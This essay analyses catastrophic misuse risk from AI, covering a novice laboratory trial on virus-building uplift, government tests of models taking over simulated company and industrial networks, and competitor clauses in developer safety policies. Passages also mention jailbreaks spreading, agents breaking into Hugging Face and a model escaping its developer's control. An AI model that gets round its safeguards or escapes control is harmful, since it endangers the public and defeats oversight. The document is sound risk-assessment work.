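A model that counts a few criminal groups leaves out one worry about widely available systems, which is that nobody knows who all the users are. Suppose each of *n* users has a small chance *q* of causing a disaster over some period, and that these chances are independent. The chance that a given user causes no disaster is 1 − *q*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

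1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With a million users and *q* of one in a million, this comes to 63 per cent. With half as many users, it is 39 per cent. The expected number of disasters halves, from one to a half, but the chance of at least one falls by less because the larger group would sometimes cause several. When the expected number is much higher, halving the users barely changes the chance. With ten million users and the same *q*, a disaster is almost certain, and with five million the chance is still above 99 per cent.

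Nick Bostrom gave this worry its general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. None has been drawn so far, but one might be. In his best-known example, he imagines that setting off a nuclear explosion takes no rare material, only some glass, some metal and an electric current. If anyone could make a bomb at home, a few people would use one, and cities could hardly survive. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities like this, and that devastation is then extremely likely unless civilisation becomes much better at policing dangerous acts and at governing itself globally. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

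In that example, *q* is not small for anyone who wants a bomb. An AI system that explains virology is much less dangerous if nearly everyone who tries to use the explanation still fails, so the argument from wide access needs evidence about *q*.

The formula wrongly assumes that every user is equally likely to cause a disaster, when almost nobody would attempt one. More realistically, a million users might include 100 would-be attackers, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance of a disaster is again 63 per cent, but the effect of a restriction now depends on which users it removes. If it removes half of the attackers along with half of everyone else, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. If only honest users obey it, the chance stays at 63 per cent. An identity check that kept out 90 of the 100 attackers and hardly anyone else would bring it below 10 per cent.

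It is also doubtful that users succeed or fail independently. One person can publish a jailbreak that works for everyone, and one vaccine or software patch can defeat many attackers at once. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a dangerous method works at all and that, if it does, each of a million users has a two-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Each user's overall chance is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one disaster falls from 63 to 43 per cent. If the method does work, the expected number of disasters is two instead of one.

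The largest problem is that nobody has measured *q*. With a million users, the chance that at least one causes mass harm is 63 per cent if *q* is one in a million, but 0.1 per cent if *q* is one in a billion, and no available evidence fixes *q* to within a factor of a thousand. *q* should also include only the chance that the system adds, since some attackers would succeed without it. The formula therefore cannot show that a system is dangerous, only that a tiny risk per user is not enough to conclude that it is safe.

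### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct evidence of how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

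Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a laboratory virus that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

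AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made success somewhat less likely, or more than twice as likely.

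The models did worst where the work needed precise details. Participants could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when they had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, the models often made mistakes that a novice could not spot. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

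The main result is compatible with AI giving some uplift. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval for the core sequence also extends to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or a rate of about 17 per cent, so the trial alone cannot rule out a rise of ten percentage points. A rise of that size could be important. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe work by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, who estimate how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI enabled an extra ten in every hundred science undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

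The trial also did not require participants to find a laboratory, buy materials or join the steps into one project. A real attacker would have to do all three, which would make success less likely. But the participants were not experts, could not work on the problem outside the sessions, and used models from mid-2025, well behind those on sale in late 2026. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

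### Attacks on simulated networks

Tests of hacking ability usually measure what a model can do when it carries out the attack itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports a British government body's tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The Institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

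Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with about 16 for an earlier Claude model. The AI Security Institute also tested a newer version of the model, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is more relevant to mass harm because it simulates an industrial control system, the kind that runs physical equipment, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* explains.

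Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the apparent improvement from three to six could be partly luck. But a single success is enough to show that a model can complete the whole chain, and an attacker can usually try more than once. The improvement also came without a new model release, so an assessment made at launch can go out of date even if the product's name hasn't changed.

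The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The testers also told the model to attack and gave it network access, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes. The tests therefore can't show that the model would get through a well-run power company's defenses, or how many people would lose power and for how long if it did. But if the model can complete all 32 steps alone, a user who can get past its safeguards no longer has to be a skilled hacker.

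### Documented misuse

Providers of hosted models sometimes publish cases of attempted misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. The proposal was to enhance mutations that would make the virus progressively more harmful, according to the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic acknowledged that such work can lead to better vaccines and treatments as well as a more dangerous pathogen.

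The case is evidence that people make dangerous requests of these systems. It does not show that this person meant harm, had a laboratory or would have succeeded if the system had answered. The account also comes from the company that did the blocking, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. The evidence of harm is more direct in hacking. CrowdStrike, for example, found attacks that used DeepSeek's model. But an attacker who used AI might have succeeded without it, so even a confirmed attack does not show how much the AI helped.

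Published cases are also a poor guide to how common misuse is. A provider can report only the misuse it detects, which is very little for open-weight models. One provider may also report more cases than others because it looks harder for them.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) says that frontier developers and the risk teams of government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help as a credible concern. It makes nine predictions about how the first one might happen. When informed people take a danger seriously, that is a reason to investigate it, but not independent evidence of how likely it is.

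### What a quiet record can rule out

People who oppose a restriction can reply that the system has been in wide use for years and no catastrophe has happened. Since few users ever attempt one, such a record is weak evidence of safety, and a statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how weak. If an event has a constant chance *r* each day, the chance of 1,000 days without it is (1 − *r*)^1,000. That falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3 in 1,000. So after 1,000 quiet days one can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the daily chance is below about 0.003, and

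0.003 × 365 ≈ 1.1 disasters a year.

Nearly three years without a disaster are still compatible with a rate of about one a year, and dividing the record among many users does not change that. If a million people used the system every day, the upper bound on each person's daily chance of causing a disaster would be three in a billion, but multiplying that by a million users and 365 days still gives 1.1 disasters a year.

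This figure is an upper limit, not a forecast. A record of 1,000 days without a disaster does rule out the most alarming predictions, since it would be almost impossible if disasters happened once a month. But it is little help in distinguishing between the rates that matter most for policy. If the true rate were one disaster in ten years, the chance of such a record would be about 76 per cent, so the record is only weak evidence that the rate is lower. Ruling out a rate of one disaster a century in this way would take about 300 years without a disaster.

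Other evidence can support a lower estimate than the rule of three gives. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks, and this record is much longer than any AI model's. However, it mostly shows how rare attacks were when attackers had worse tools. The rule of three also assumes a constant rate, but models improve, jailbreaks spread and an attack may take years to prepare. Most participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had not finished the core sequence after eight weeks in a ready-made laboratory, so a serious plot that began when a model launched could still be under way long afterwards.

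### The sceptics of catastrophe

Many sceptics think that the feared routes to catastrophe rarely work in practice. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Los Angeles Times that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water". In the Breakthrough Journal, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm ask people to examine the actual pathways to disaster. They say that new risks usually resemble old ones, and that remedies are more readily available than either alarmists or their critics suppose. Their example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had switched off the standard safeguards of its commercial products, and the agents often used methods that human hackers have used for decades.

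Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) makes a related complaint that talk of human extinction makes almost any sacrifice seem tolerable, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. In 1942 scientists on the bomb project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found that it could not. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* adds that published probabilities of extinction from AI do not come from a validated method and may be only guesses, which makes them a poor basis for limiting people's freedom.

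The laboratory trial gives the sceptics some support. The best models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests. In a companion study, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the core sequence. The actual figures were about half the prediction for the internet group and a fifth of that for the AI group, so anyone who had estimated the danger from test scores or expert opinion would have greatly overestimated it.

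In hacking, by contrast, no model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but about a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them, Help Net Security reports. A sceptic who judged the danger by what models could do in practice in early 2025 would soon have been wrong. The practical obstacles found in testing a system are good evidence about how dangerous that system is, but weaker evidence about its successors.

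Much of the sceptics' case is also about extinction or AI systems that pursue their own goals, but a system could cause mass harm without either. The Breakthrough Journal essay accepts that governments, criminals and other groups could do terrible damage with these tools. Nobody can yet settle the pathogen question with a calculation from physics, as the bomb scientists settled theirs, because the answer depends on what people with varying skills manage to do. A government that waits for firmer evidence may not get it until an attack has happened.

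The sceptics can fairly demand evidence about particular steps. A route with five steps that each succeed half the time has a 3 per cent chance of success. If there are ten such routes and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent, so refuting a single route may not remove much of the danger. But the 27 per cent depends on the estimates for each step. If nobody has examined the routes, each could just as well have a one-in-a-million chance of success.

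## Choosing what to compare the system's risk with

Even when there is a plausible route to mass harm, it may be unclear how much of the danger comes from this system, because the attacker might have managed with a search engine or another developer's model. A system's marginal risk is the risk it adds over a baseline such as one of these, and it can be high on one baseline and almost zero on another. Two people may therefore agree on every fact but disagree about whether a system is dangerous because they are using different baselines.

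### A method from 2024

In early 2024 some researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The same information was available on the internet, so it was unclear whether the models made anyone more dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues designed their six-step method to bring disagreements like this into the open. It covers one kind of misuse at a time, and an analyst who follows it should:

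1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this risk existed without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps about defences are easy to skip. A model may write a very persuasive fraudulent email, but spam filters can catch such emails whether a person or a machine wrote them. The quality of the email therefore doesn't show that more people will lose money.

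Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse: targeted email fraud, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the studies were incomplete. None of these was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk to society, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

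Kapoor and colleagues also made two preliminary assessments. For the automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Hackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and they knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the work. For sexual images made without consent, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable, and there were already real victims. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models could produce them of a specific person, needed little skill, and often ran on a laptop or phone.

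These ratings describe early 2024, when Llama 2 was a prominent open model, and the one for hacking is out of date. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has taken over simulated company networks, and CrowdStrike has found hackers using DeepSeek's open-weight model in real attacks. Neither fact measures how much risk open models add, but an analyst can no longer complete the fourth step by pointing to a lack of cases. The analyst also now needs evidence for the assumptions behind the low rating, which were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

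The evidence in biology has improved, but its overall findings have changed little. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet. The later trial with novices measured what people could do in a laboratory, which is a more direct test of the risk, but its result was too imprecise to rule out a worrying effect.

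The method has lasted better than the ratings, but it works only for threats that somebody has thought of. A model could score low in all seven categories and still be unsafe.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

In the fourth step, the analyst has to choose what to compare the system's risk with. Kapoor and colleagues mention older technology and the same model offered only as a hosted service. They warn against assuming that the hosted version would be safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

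*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes two baselines that are easy to confuse. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline applies.

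The choice of baseline can change the estimate of a system's added risk by a factor of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic would be 10 in 10,000 without modern AI, is 30 in 10,000 with the models already released, and would be 32 in 10,000 if a new model joined them. If the new model were the only one in existence, the chance would be 31 in 10,000. The new model then adds 21 in 10,000 compared with a world without modern AI, and 2 in 10,000 compared with a world that has the existing models. If the pandemic would kill a million people, those increases are 2,100 and 200 expected deaths a year.

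Both figures are correct. The first measures how dangerous the capability is, and the second measures the difference one release makes while everyone else carries on as before. People rely on the second when they argue that someone else will do it anyway. The laboratory trial used a pre-AI baseline, because the comparison group had the internet but no AI. Anthropic used a post-AI baseline when it compared Fable 5 with other companies' models.

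*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal risk mainly for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. A danger that AI creates, such as a system escaping its developer's control, has no earlier level of risk to subtract. The paper also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 per cent more deaths from shark attacks. In the pandemic example, the new model raises the existing risk by only about 7 per cent, but that amounts to 200 expected deaths a year.

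Even a "post-AI" baseline is ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that it might include a company's own earlier models or only its competitors' models. If it includes the company's own, a developer that already sells the most dangerous model on the market can use it to excuse the next one. It is also unclear whether to count models that rivals are expected to release soon. If every company counts them, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

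A pre-AI baseline also has practical problems. Researchers can forbid one group in a trial to use chatbots, but they cannot easily remove what people have already learned from them, or the AI-written pages in search results. An analyst also has to decide whether the baseline should include other changes since 2023, such as cheaper laboratory equipment. More seriously, a pre-AI comparison can make a restriction look far more useful than it is. In the example, withdrawing the new model while the other models stayed available would lower the yearly chance of a pandemic by 2 in 10,000, not 21.

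### How small increases add up

A post-AI baseline moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous model. Imagine a rule that lets each new model be up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest model already out. If the riskiest model today has a risk of *R* and every release uses the full allowance, the risk after *n* releases is

*R* × 1.1^*n*.

After twelve releases, the risk is 1.1^12, or about 3.1, times *R*. Each model passed its test, and nobody broke the rule or decided that tripling the risk was acceptable. Six developers releasing two models a year each would reach that level in one year.

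A fixed baseline prevents this. If every model had to stay within 10 per cent of the original *R*, the first release would pass and the second, at 1.21 times *R*, would fail. Letting each release add a fixed tenth of the original *R*, instead of a percentage of the previous release's risk, would only slow the drift, because twelve releases could still bring the risk to 2.2 times its starting level.

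The calculation assumes that developers use the whole allowance every time, which they may not, and that defences stay the same. But it also assumes that developers can measure a 10 per cent increase, which makes the rule look stricter than it would be in practice. The trial with novices would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. A trial of that size would usually miss a 10 per cent increase, so an honest developer could exceed the allowance repeatedly and find no significant difference each time.

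*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* describes the same danger, that each model may look safe when judged only by the risk it adds, while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers specify their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it gets too high. The last is the hardest to follow because no single developer controls the total.

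### Clauses about competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted 13 organisations with AI safety policies by October 2025. At least six of these policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

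The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area, but only if doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". When it announced this exception, OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism.

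That last promise stops OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than a careless rival's, but still lets it weaken them almost to the rival's level. If several companies had the same clause, one company that dropped its safeguards could lead all the others to weaken theirs nearly as much.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar exception. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

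Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plans include maintaining or improving its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does commit to staying in line with them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. This commitment holds Anthropic to a stricter standard when its rivals behave well, whereas the May 2025 clause allowed a laxer one when a rival behaved badly.

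Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others went ahead, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, so "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second reason. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. This is a fair criticism of the old policy, though a company under competitive pressure also has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are careless.

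The new policy describes the older one as committing Anthropic to safeguards regardless of what others did, which overstates the change, given the exception of May 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He accepts that it had been easy to get a different impression and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

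Anthropic uses both kinds of baseline in this policy. A footnote to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons compares the model with "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023", which is a pre-AI baseline. The argument about collective action uses a post-AI baseline. The two uses are consistent because the footnote helps decide whether a capability is dangerous, while the argument concerns what one company should do about it.

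Meta's 2025 framework included a comparison with competitors' models in its definition of danger. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If this test were applied strictly, it would raise the same problem as Parfit's two gunmen, since two equally dangerous models would each fall below the threshold because an attacker could use the other one.

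Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably. A company would have to know how capable the rival's model is, how good its safeguards are, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk unchanged. Even assessing its own model is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards while unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A rival's safeguards are harder to assess, because some may be confidential and others may not show in the model's behaviour.

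Williams and colleagues also argue that the total risk would stay the same only under conditions that may not hold. For example, would-be attackers might not know about the rival's model, or might get more from using two models together than from either alone. The case for assuming that total risk stays the same is even weaker for accidents. If one model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second provider that carelessly releases a model with the same flaw exposes another set of users to bad advice. If each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent.

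An AI company that removes a safeguard because a rival has none may also face legal trouble. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends his career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that he would have become ill even if he had never worked there, but some courts would hold every operator liable anyway. The AI company would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had already recognised the risk and added a safeguard.

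### "Marginal risk is BS"

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, rejects the whole approach. It appears to be by the AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger, whose profile on the forum LessWrong links to the newsletter. The post compares AI developers with a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous and is so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each month. The post argues that the laboratory's conduct would not become acceptable if a second laboratory were equally careless. It adds that other industries don't generally accept this excuse for endangering people, and that the excuse works against cooperation, since everyone should agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks.

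The post also makes practical objections. There are only three to ten leading developers, depending on how one counts, so one developer's share of the risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. A tenth of an unacceptable risk of extinction is probably still unacceptable. A developer can also get around a limit on marginal risk by making the same progress through smaller, more frequent releases. A limit of 10 per cent per release, for example, would allow the risk to rise by about a third over three releases. Small increases also add up across developers, so ten companies that each add 1 per cent in a month add about 10 per cent between them.

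A commenter disputed the claim about shares with a deliberately simple model. Each developer independently has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and it has a 10 per cent chance of having made its system safe enough. With *k* developers, the chance of disaster is

(1 − 0.2^*k*) × 0.9.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of disaster | Percentage points added by the last developer |
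|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 |

The third developer adds less than three percentage points, far below a third of the total. The post now acknowledges in a footnote that simple division overestimates marginal risk. If either of two rogue systems would have killed everyone, the second makes no difference. Developers also use similar technology, so their systems are likely to be safe or unsafe together. The footnote adds that more developers mean more competition, which may encourage more risk-taking.

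The commenter's result depends on the risk already being enormous. In the virus example, where each laboratory's monthly risk is 1 per cent, a second laboratory nearly doubles the total, from 1 to 1.99 per cent. Whether one more careless developer matters therefore depends on how high the risk already is, and people who disagree about the existing risk will also disagree about whether the developer matters.

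The model also leaves out coordination, as the commenter acknowledged. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would reduce the chance of disaster by only 2.9 percentage points. But if all three withdrew together, the chance would fall from 89.3% to zero, which is about 80 points more than the three separate reductions combined. A regulator that evaluated the developers one at a time against a post-AI baseline could therefore find that none of them mattered much.

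Nor do the other developers' decisions have to stay fixed. Suppose one company's withdrawal has a 20 per cent chance of persuading the other two to follow. The expected reduction is then

0.8 × 2.9 + 0.2 × 89.3 ≈ 20 points,

or about seven times the figure that leaves their reaction out. The 20 per cent is invented, and a cynic might put it near zero. But anyone who relies on the 2.9 has assumed that it is exactly zero.

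Another commenter thought the post had missed the real motive of people who work on advanced AI, who do so because they expect to improve the odds of a good future, not because they think they add little to the risk. The same model gives this view some support. If one of the three developers had a 40 per cent chance of making its system safe, instead of 10, the chance of disaster would fall from 89.3 to 79.4 per cent, a bigger drop than if it withdrew and nobody followed. This again depends on the company really being safer than its rivals. The post's author replied that the post was criticising how institutions use the concept to justify unacceptable risks, not anyone's personal reasons.

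These objections leave the concept of marginal risk intact, but they succeed against treating a small marginal risk as permission.

### Comparisons in other industries

Engineers in other fields compare new products with old ones too. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation whose French initials stand for "globally at least as good". It requires a new rail system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

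This rule resembles a post-AI baseline but differs in three ways. First, it compares a new system with the best current practice, while a competitor clause compares a model with the least careful rival. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. Second, the railway rule allows no increase in risk, so a series of approvals cannot make the railway steadily more dangerous. Third, a new signalling system usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model usually joins the models already on the market, so total harm can rise even if each model is as safe as the last.

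They do find a closer parallel to the AI companies' reasoning in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may decide that one more adds fairly little risk, though they would judge a new pathogen differently. But biosecurity research is under strict oversight, so a laboratory does not decide for itself that the added risk is acceptable.

Medical devices in the United States show how comparison with earlier products can fail. A manufacturer can bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. The earlier device may have reached the market the same way. Small differences can therefore add up to a device quite unlike any that doctors have properly tested in patients.

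The best-known failure is the metal-on-metal hip, an artificial joint in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, brought its ASR hip system to the US market through the equivalence route. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after an unusually high number of patients needed early repeat surgery. Metal debris from the joint could damage the surrounding tissue. The Food and Drug Administration later required manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips to apply for full approval, with direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

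The hip case closely resembles drift, because in both, nobody checks the latest product against the first in the chain. One difference is that the hip's makers had to argue that their product was equivalent to an earlier one, while a rule with a 10 per cent allowance openly permits each model to be worse than the last. Another is that surgeons could stop implanting the hip after the recall, whereas a developer cannot stop people from using copies of an open-weight model.

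*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds more generally that new AI safety practices often fit badly with established risk management, or may undermine it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model creates heightened marginal risk and is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. That is a sensible way to choose which dangers to study first, but it becomes a problem if "existing tools" comes to include recently released models.

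### Which baseline suits which decision

No baseline is right for every purpose. The choice should follow from the decision and from who is making it.

| Decision | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Does the system have a capability that could contribute to mass harm? | A pre-AI baseline with a fixed date |
| Should one company release or withdraw its model while its rivals carry on? | A post-AI baseline, with an allowance for how rivals may react |
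| Should a developer publish a model's weights or only host it? | The same model as a hosted service, with safeguards as good as they really are |
| Should a government restrict a group of similar models together? | The world without that whole group |
| Has the danger from AI as a whole become too great? | The total risk, tracked from a fixed starting point |

Someone deciding whether to restrict a released system needs at least two of these comparisons. Comparing the system with a pre-AI baseline shows whether the capability is worth worrying about. Comparing the world with the restriction to the world without it shows what the restriction would achieve, as long as both include the other models that will stay available. A decision-maker who relies only on the first comparison will exaggerate the benefit of acting alone, while relying only on the second makes it easy to overlook a large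 danger to which many models contribute.

In the pandemic example, withdrawing one model lowers the risk from 32 in 10,000 to 30. If a government could withdraw every model with the same capability, the baseline would be the original risk of 10 in 10,000, and the restriction could lower the risk by up to 22 in 10,000. But the government may not be able to reach every model, so the baseline should include any foreign models or downloaded copies that would remain in use.

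## Finding out how available the dangerous capability is

Comparing a system with its alternatives requires knowing what those alternatives can do and who can use them. People often skip this work by saying "anyone can already do this", as if it were a single fact. Someone who makes the claim should be able to answer five questions about the alternative they have in mind:

1. Can it do the dangerous task itself, and how reliably?
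2. Who can get it?
3. What would the task cost, and what hardware would it take?
4. How much skill does the user need?
5. Which safeguards still work?

The other four questions matter only if the alternative can do the task, and their answers have to be considered together. For example, most people can use a free model that needs a room full of servers only if another company runs it for them, and that company may add its own safeguards.

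There are several degrees of availability between a secret model and one that runs on any laptop. For example, OpenAI offers its security model GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers, according to a company post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (November 2026).

| Who can use the system | Example | Main obstacles for an attacker |
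|---|---|---|
| Customers the developer has approved | GPT-6 Cyber | Getting approval, then avoiding detection |
| Anyone with an account | Most hosted chatbots | Safeguards, monitoring and account bans |
| Anyone who can download it and has data-centre hardware | The largest open-weight models | Hardware and skill |
| Anyone with a good home computer | Small open-weight models | Skill and the model's own limits |

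The lower rows are not always more dangerous. A beginner may get more help from a hosted model with weak safeguards than from a powerful open-weight model he can't run.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones, so the claim that "anyone can already do this" is often false for some months after an advance. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average delay at four months. It used an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the delay.

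This count is generous to open models, because Epoch recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of them. Under a strict count, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher than the older leader's, the average delay would be six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. By the strict count, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. But the margins of error on the two scores overlap heavily, so the generous count may treat K2.6 as having caught up.

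Epoch thinks its figure may understate the true gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and closed developers sometimes keep their best models to themselves. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them may use outside hosting companies, whose versions of open models can perform worse.

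An average over many subjects may be a poor guide to one dangerous skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking alone, using 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks need some technical background, and the hardest normally need ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

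GLM-5.2 did less well on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI's overall estimate of the lag is therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on The Last Ones, since it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not itself at the frontier. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall because it cannot sustain a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

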